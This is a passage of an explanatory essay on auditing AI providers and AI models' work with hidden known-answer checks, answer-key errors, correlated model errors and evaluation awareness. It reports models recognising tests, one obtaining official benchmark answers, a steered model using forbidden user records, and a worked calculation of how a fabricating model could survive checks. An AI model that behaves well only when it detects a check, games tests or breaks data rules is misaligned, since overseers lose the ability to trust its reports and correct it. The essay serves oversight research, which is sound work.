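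A provider could recognise the test requests in several of the checks above and behave well only for those. Miao and colleagues send five unusual prompts 50 times each, which does not look like normal traffic, and they leave providers that recognise the prompts to future work. Moonshot publishes half of its test requests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could cheat whenever the temperature is not zero. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using prompts like those of real users and sending each one only once. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cannot tell the auditor from other customers. The auditor identifies itself after every audit, so this probably requires new accounts.

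It is safer to check real customers' requests, chosen at random after the provider has answered them. The provider cannot change a reply that the customer already has, and if it fixed the seed or sent a commitment with the reply, it cannot later invent a different calculation to explain that reply. The check works even if the provider knows the method, as long as it cannot predict which requests the auditor will pick. But the provider has to share seeds or produce commitments and proofs, whereas a customer can send test prompts without asking permission.

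Trusted hardware also works without hidden audits. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights they loaded, so the evidence covers every request. Cai and colleagues tested this protection on one Nvidia H100 and found that it reduced output by about 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once and by about 15% when it handled one. The provider has to buy suitable hardware and offer the certificates, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

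## Auditing an AI model's work with known answers

A customer who is sure which model a provider is running still has to find out how often that model is wrong. Here the participant is the AI model, and the supervisor is whoever uses its work. The supervisor can test the model much as one would test a volunteer's computer.

### From hidden checks to an error rate

The supervisor randomly mixes tasks with known answers into similar real work, then uses the model's failure rate on those tasks to estimate how often it errs on the rest.

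*HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of an offline first-aid assistant, used planted answers to check four AI models that graded first-aid answers from 0 to 5. Each model graded 287 real answers and 45 planted ones, and the researchers had set an expected range of scores for each planted answer. For example, a copy of the reference answer was expected to score 4 or 5, and a fluent but unhelpful answer no more than 3. Six of the planted answers contained a deliberate safety violation. All four models scored all 45 within the expected ranges and caught all six violations.

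A perfect record does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a model errs on a fraction e of tasks, independently each time, it passes n checks in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The supervisor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would give a perfect record less than a 5% chance. The highest error rate it cannot rule out is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. With no failures in 100 checks, the limit is 2.95%. For the 45 planted first-aid answers it is 6.4%, and for the six safety violations alone it is 39%. A grader that missed a third of all violations would still have had a 9% chance of catching those six.

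The limit rises with each failure. An exact calculation gives these values, again at 95% confidence:

| Failures | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The supervisor should fix the number of checks in advance, because stopping after a lucky run makes the model look better than it is. Even an error rate limit of 3% allows up to about 300 wrong answers in 10,000 real tasks.

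These figures apply to the real work only if the model cannot recognise the checks and the checks are as hard as the real tasks. Suppose 80% of the real tasks are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 20% are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 4.8%. If all 100 checks are routine, the model has a 37% chance of passing every one, and the supervisor would then wrongly conclude that the overall rate is below 3%. The supervisor can avoid this mistake by planting checks of both kinds and calculating a separate limit on the error rate for each.

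The planted first-aid answers have this weakness because most were either very good or clearly bad. A grader that can tell these apart may still misjudge a mediocre answer. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example from an audit of an automatic scoring system. On a representative sample of answers, a second AI model confirmed 87% of the system's positive verdicts. The confirmation rates for different kinds of prompt changed on a sample with extra difficult cases.

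### Many copies of one participant

Planted tasks keep several of their advantages when the participant is an AI model. The supervisor doesn't need to understand how the model reaches its answers and can change the share of checks at any time. If 5% of tasks are checks, the supervisor gets 100 checks for every 1,900 real tasks, and the model does about 5% more work.

Preparing the answers can cost far more than running the checks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best of the five AI agents tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost an average of $2.33 per problem. To rule out an error rate above 1%, a supervisor needs 299 checks without a failure. At these rates, running the checks would cost about $700, but preparing the answers could take up to 300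 days of expert work.

Checking one volunteer's computer provides little evidence about anyone else's. But a provider may run thousands of copies of one AI model, and 100 checks spread among the copies test them all, so fewer checks are needed than for the same number of volunteers' machines. The copies also share their faults, so banning the one that failed a check would leave the same faults in the rest.

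A model's errors also tend to recur on similar tasks. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, included each question twice, with different sets of documents. An error on the first version made an error on the second 3 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model. Ten versions of one question are therefore weaker evidence than ten different questions. If many of the checks come from the same template, a supervisor who uses the formula above will be too confident.

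When the model fails too many checks, the supervisor can reject its work, stop using it or have its developer retrain it. A fine would have no effect on the model. Rejecting the work resembles backtracking, except that the supervisor should discard similar results from every copy of the model. After retraining, the supervisor needs new checks, because the model may have learned the answers to the old ones. The checks that the earlier version passed are also weak evidence about the new one.

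### When the answer key is wrong

These checks assume that the supervisor's answers are right. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, but it seemed to have failed several more problems when Chandra and colleagues first marked its work. They consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in all of these cases.

After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept every convention the agents had used.

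*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions from six widely used physics tests, including many that models appeared to have failed. Of the 308 errors they found, they traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

Some of the faults were simple. An automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equal value √6·P/18. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79% on one test and from 32% to 87.5% on another. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the physicists dropped some questions and rewrote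 others.

A faulty answer key does the most damage when the model is good. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and the model never gives the same wrong answer. A perfect model would have only a 4.8% chance of passing all of 100 checks. A model that errs on 2% of tasks would fail about 4.9% of the checks, and its answer would be correct in about 60% of those failures. If it errs on only 0.2% of tasks, that share rises to 94%. Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on a flawed test can penalise correct reasoning.

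The supervisor should therefore review failures before acting on them. But if it reviews only failures, its corrections can only raise the score. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, so they could not find wrong answers that had passed. A wrong answer passes if the key contains the same mistake. This is unlikely for the long numerical answers in Chandra and colleagues' problems, but much more likely for multiple-choice questions. It makes sense to review some passes too, and to have reviewers work out the answer before they see the model's.

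Other models can help find errors in a key, but they raise many false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit that flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when most of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. Another AI model, with access to authoritative sources, checked 998 of these questions and concluded that the key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The method also misses any error in the key that the models share.

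### Work without an answer key

Some tasks have no exact answer to plant. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build an answer key for one of these, the task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised preferences held with strong confidence. For the final test, they chose 92 pairs in which the two scores also differed by at least two points. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with this answer key 77% of the time.

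The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Some of the models' faults were easy to identify. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

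A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Haste explains some of the disagreement, because in 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal. But 44% came from differing expectations about what would work or differing views of what matters in a proposal, and more time might not settle those.

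A model as good as the researchers would fail about 23 of every 100 checks against a key like this, so the key cannot show that a model's error rate is below 3%. The supervisor can only test whether the model agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another. A hundred or so pairs are enough to tell 60% agreement from 77%, but telling 75% from 77% would take well over a thousand. The selected pairs are also easier than many real choices because they leave out cases in which researchers saw little difference.

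A second answer key can show whether a result depends on who wrote the first. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify unsound research proposals, using one key based on reviews for a machine-learning conference and another from experts who saw only the proposals. On average, the models caught about 35% of the unsound proposals under either key, so the poor result is unlikely to be due to errors peculiar to one key.

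For some open-ended work, the supervisor can measure results instead of collecting opinions. In *TasteVal* (2026), AI systems and human experts attempt the same research tasks with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant, and the AI results are compared with the best human result on each task. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but at least two experts have to attempt every task, and somebody must be able to measure how well each attempt turned out.

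Research is harder to check when nobody can measure its value at the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not show that such work is correct. One alternative is to train models on similar tasks that people can judge and rely on what they learn carrying over. The other is to divide the work into parts that people can check. Auditing with known answers also relies on performance carrying over, since answers exist only for the easier tasks, and a model's record on those may be a poor guide to the rest.

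### When models make the same mistakes

A supervisor without a key can give the same task to a second model and compare the answers. As with volunteers' computers, this works well only if the two seldom fail on the same tasks. Suppose each model errs on 10% of tasks, and compare independent errors with a case in which the second model fails on 60% of the tasks that the first gets wrong:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
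|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| One wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |

If both models give the same answer whenever both are wrong, the supervisor will accept those answers. About 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong if the models' errors are independent, and 6.5% are wrong if the models share errors. With shared errors, the second model doubles the cost but removes only about a third of the errors. Models that share errors also agree on 92% of tasks instead of 82%, so they look more reliable.

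Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, with mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

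Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the majority view of 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

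k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. The measured average was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. By the same formula, the two models in the example above, with a correlation of 0.56, are worth about 1.3 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulation and the real panel.

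A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong option often won the vote. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on 32 difficult medical cases, all seven failed the same 11 cases.

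Two copies of the same model are a particularly poor choice for redundancy. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one failed. Some of these joint failures may have come from errors the first agent passed on. But replacing the second agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the link between their failures, so the shared model accounts for at least part of it. Choosing the replacement from another company brought no significant further improvement.

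How differently two models write may be a better guide to whether they will make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns each pair of 38 models shared in their outputs. They then counted shared errors on ten other tests, allowing for wrong options that attract most models. The least similar fifth of the pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar fifth.

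Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) examined three AI reviewers that approved an action if two agreed. When the documents that all three retrieved contained a fault, they approved 96.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 0.7% without the fault. Giving the reviewers separate sources may therefore matter as much as using different models.

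Errors in the answer key can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the measured correlation between models from six companies fell to 0.21 after a review of the scoring. The size of the correlation depended heavily on who did the marking.

Comparing answers can still work well when each participant is very accurate, even if their errors are not independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote many versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Most versions never failed. Versions failed together on only 429 inputs, or about one in 2,300, although this was 3.7 times as many as independent errors would produce.

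### Proofs that need no sampling

The supervisor does not need samples or second opinions if it can easily verify every answer. For mathematics, it can ask the model to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the rules. The checking program accepts only valid proofs, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise tests. This check covers every result, as do the proofs that GIMPS collects from its volunteers.

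AI agents already solve major open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues cite, among other examples, a proof of the "dying percolation conjecture" that has a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns random networks at the point where an infinite connected cluster is about to appear.

The supervisor still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem will pass. Many tasks, such as choosing between two research proposals, have no formal statement to prove. A supervisor with both kinds of task can require proofs where they are possible and save its known-answer tasks for the rest.

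## Whether AI models can tell checks from real work

Known-answer tasks give a fair estimate of a model's error rate only if the model treats them like the rest of its work. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could prevent this. Researchers have measured it in four ways:

- whether the model's internal activity differs between tests and real use
- whether the model can say which is which when somebody asks
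- whether it remarks, unprompted, that it seems to be taking a test
- whether it behaves differently as a result.

Only a change in behaviour can mislead the supervisor. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, so many studies measure one of the others.

### Labelling transcripts on request

Research on this question has followed the approach of Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which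 are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to affect anyone in the real world. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the company's highest AUROC, so models released since then may well do better.

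A model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. On the same transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. Both answers may be reasonable, because a test can consist of realistic work.

The models also raise many false alarms. In a separate comparison, six models rated real coding sessions, and on average about half of their answers wrongly identified the session as a test. Three of the strongest models gave average scores above 0.83 for a selection of benchmarks. The models seem to lean towards calling everything a test, perhaps partly because most of the questions mention evaluation. If the questions raise all scores equally, they do not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

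Some models mainly recognise the format of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models were better than chance at telling tests from real use. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing, and labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests.

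Even a small AI model may pick out a supervisor's checks if they look like exam questions and the real tasks don't. A model relying on that difference would have few clues if the real tasks looked like exam questions too.

### Unprompted remarks and internal signals

A supervisor who can read a model's written reasoning could count remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in early 2026 while testing whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. It also asked the models directly. Anthropic printed the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model:

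| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 recognised the tests best of the three models but mentioned them least, so a supervisor who counted only those mentions would have concluded that awareness of the tests had fallen.

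Remark rates also vary widely between settings. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no remarks from most of the open models it tested, even in scenarios meant to tempt an agent to misbehave.

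Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the remarks of six open models with their internal activity. The models had 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, each pair differing only in whether the prompt suggested a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the two versions to get a "direction", then measured how far new prompts lay along it. At each model's best layer, this measure distinguished real users' prompts from questions in MASK, an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7.

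The same models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had another AI model grade them for signs of test awareness. At most 6.1% of a model's answers showed any sign, and nearly all of these were weak or ambiguous. The internal signal did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction.

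The 6.1% figure depends on a strict grader, instructed to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Heidari and colleagues also had the answers graded on a scale from 0 to 100. For the trained versions of the Olmo 3 models, this second grader scored 57% to 67% of answers above zero, compared with 3% to 6% for the strict grader. A remark rate therefore means little without the grading rule used to produce it.

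A model's internal activity can also differ between the two kinds of prompt even when the model labels them wrongly. Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of prompts, which cut the Gemma model's accuracy at labelling them from 57.5% to 33.8%. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity still separated the two kinds almost perfectly.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) studied open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. According to Jonnalagadda (2026), the team intervened partway through this reasoning to add or remove sentences about being tested. Neither change had much effect on what the models did.

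This is good evidence that the sentence itself matters little, but weaker evidence about recognition, because whatever led the model to write the sentence is still there after the sentence is deleted.

Other researchers have changed a model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its code when it recognised a test. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), steering then made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that steering can remove a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, but the researchers had trained that difference into the model themselves.

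Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers steered the model before its release by suppressing internal features linked to recognising tests, including one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to train a system on 4.1 million user records marked "do not use". With that feature suppressed, it used the records and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

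Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved more than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and natural variation in the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. Anthropic adds that the effect need not involve deliberate deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. For a supervisor, the problem is much the same if real work lacks that reminder.

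A more serious problem is that steering may change behaviour directly, rather than by changing whether the model recognises a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested. When they fixed the activity of these neurons at its usual level for other text, remarks about tests almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

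The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, which fits Knecht and colleagues' finding. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. The remaining 40% or so could come from unspoken recognition or from some other overlap. Nobody has made the same calculation for Sonnet 4.5, but a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could plausibly make a model more careful with real suspicious requests too. The Sonnet results may therefore overstate the effect of recognising a test.

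Telling a model about its situation gives equally mixed results. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models were careful only during tests, saying that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance. Both statements may just make a request sound more serious.

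The same researchers also steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the opposite of Anthropic's result. The model complied with fewer harmful requests when they steered it towards "real use" and with more when they steered it towards "test".

They then compared six measures across their models to see whether recognition, behaviour and susceptibility to manipulation were correlated. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. The models best at labelling transcripts changed their compliance least when the introduction changed. Recognising tests well is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will behave differently in them.

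Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Aranguri and Bloom (2026) in which remarks about testing raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, and experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning about evaluation reduced covert misbehaviour. They also cite a report by Coleman (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, which took a web-research test of 1,266 problems. On two of these, the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the official answer. This is especially damaging to a known-answer task, because the answer is correct but doesn't show whether the model can do the work.

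*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model, which probably sums up the evidence so far. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model remarks on testing more than earlier models did and internally distinguishes most tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects".

### The assessment that Apollo Research did not give

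Heidari and colleagues and Kaplan both mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model recognised the evaluator's tests. The evaluator was Apollo Research, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. The original account is a statement that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card.

Apollo received one early version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

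Awareness was one reason and lack of time was another. Apollo reported only that it could not rule out, with reasonable effort, that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. It had faced the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo published results for that model but could not rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested in only 2.3% of its interactions, while Apollo found "high levels" of such remarks. The two used different scenarios, so the rate seems to depend on the test as much as on the model.

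In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results for three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in reality.

### What the measured rates mean for hidden checks

A participant that does a task properly only when it recognises it as a check passes K checks with probability ρᴷ, where ρ is the share of checks it recognises. AUROC does not give ρ directly, because a model can recognise more checks by mistaking more real tasks for checks. The table illustrates this trade-off for an AUROC of 0.89, the best in *EvalDetectBench*, under three assumptions: the scores for checks and for real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, the model makes up its answer whenever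 it takes a task for real work, and the supervisor bans it after one failed check.

| Real tasks mistaken for checks | Checks recognised | Survives 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 43% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 28% | practically never |

The model has to do half of the real work to have even a 43% chance of surviving. With the 45.5% recognition rate that the UK institute measured for Opus 4.6, its chance of surviving 20 checks would be about one in seven million. On these figures, recognition in early 2026 was too poor to protect a model that fabricated most of its work.

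This conclusion rests on several untested assumptions, most importantly that a model recognises each check independently. If every check has the same giveaway, a model that notices it once may notice it every time, in which case the number of checks no longer matters.

Li and colleagues also asked models about transcripts that already contained the responses, whereas a working model would have to recognise a check before doing the task. Their tests were mostly public benchmarks, which may be easier to recognise than checks that a supervisor has matched to its own work. However, the true rates are higher if models hide what they recognise. The method assumes that models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested this.

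None of these studies describes a model that works properly only when it recognises a check. It is more realistic that a model would take slightly more care when it thinks it is being checked, and the survival formula does not cover that case. Suppose a model errs on 2% of the tasks it takes for checks and on 4% of the others. If it recognises 80% of checks and never mistakes real work for a check, its error rate is 2.4% on checks and 4% on real work. More checks of the same kind would only make the supervisor more confident in the wrong figure. If the model mistook half of its real tasks for checks, its error rate on real work would fall to 3%, and the gap would shrink from 1.6 to 0.6 percentage points.

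Checks can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences. If recognising a check does not affect the model's work, the check is as good as a hidden one.

### Building checks from real usage

Checks made from real tasks should be harder to recognise than invented ones. Anthropic took a random sample of 9,000 requests from its own programming work, reran them with Claude Opus 4.6 and looked for sabotage, but flagged no cases. By the earlier formula for a perfect record, this rules out a sabotage rate above about 1 in 3,000 with 95% confidence, if the review would have caught every case.

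Real requests are convincing, but they seldom give a model any reason to sabotage the work, and it is difficult to add one without making the task look artificial. To supply such a reason, Anthropic also wrote a scenario in which the model had to build a detection program that it had some reason to dislike. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the program, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic calls the scenario "somewhat leading and contrived" and warns that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the results.

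Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed a related method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). It removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. The rest of the conversation is real, but another model wrote the earlier replies.

Li and colleagues had six models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge whether the result came from a test. Their judgments depended on which company's model had written the original about as much as they had before the rewriting. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family, although a new model may also differ from its predecessors.

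*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Designers may also be spending effort on the wrong details, so the finding suggests asking whether anyone would really want the task done before adding invented names and documents.

This remedy requires records of real use and permission to reuse them. For known-answer tasks, the supervisor also has to work out the right answers and may get some wrong. Reusing a small set of tasks would expose them as checks, as happens with gold questions in crowdsourcing.

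### Sampling real work afterwards

When reviewers randomly sample finished work, the model has no check to recognise. This method requires a complete record of the work and a reviewer able to judge it. Anthropic also audited its staff's real early use of Opus 4.6 and again flagged no sabotage.

A reviewer must check about 3,000 results to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one result in 1,000, and twice as many if they notice only half of the bad results. The same is true of audits of AI providers.

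For samples of this size, the reviewer will often be another AI model, which may be biased. Anthropic asked several Claude models to score an agent's conduct, telling them either that Claude had done the work or that another company's model had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave better scores when told the work was Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Removing the author's name is an easy precaution, but it won't help if the reviewer recognises the style.

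Sampling real work also cannot undo a harmful action the model has already taken. Before release there is little or no real work to sample, so developers still need tests to decide whether to release a model.

### Measuring awareness alongside the result

A supervisor who has to rely on recognisable tests can at least measure how recognisable they are and whether this seems to affect the outcome. Kaplan did this in a study of how far two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, shifted towards self-interested answers after being trained on harmful medical advice. Two AI judges rated the study's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Across the 30 questions about self-interest, the shift was no larger or smaller on the more test-like ones.

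Remarks about being tested were no better as a guide to behaviour. Qwen, the reasoning model, usually made them on 11% to 15% of questions. This rose to 75% when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful advice, but the model's behaviour did not change. Kaplan found no sign that awareness of being tested had shaped the results but could not rule it out. Nearly all the questions look like tests, so the comparison cannot show how the model would answer one that doesn't.

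A stronger design gives the model a test-like and a realistic version of the same request and compares its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues recommend this, along with a control in which the two versions are identical. In their control, which used 120 harmless prompts, the results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average, so gaps of several points were unlikely to be noise.

Developers and others with access to a model's internals can also suppress the features linked to recognising a test and repeat it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring. If behaviour gets worse, Feng and colleagues' work shows that the supervisor cannot assume recognition was the reason. They could only partly separate the effect of recognition from other causes, and only because they had full access to the model. A customer who can only send requests has to rely on the model's answers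 and whatever reasoning the provider shows.
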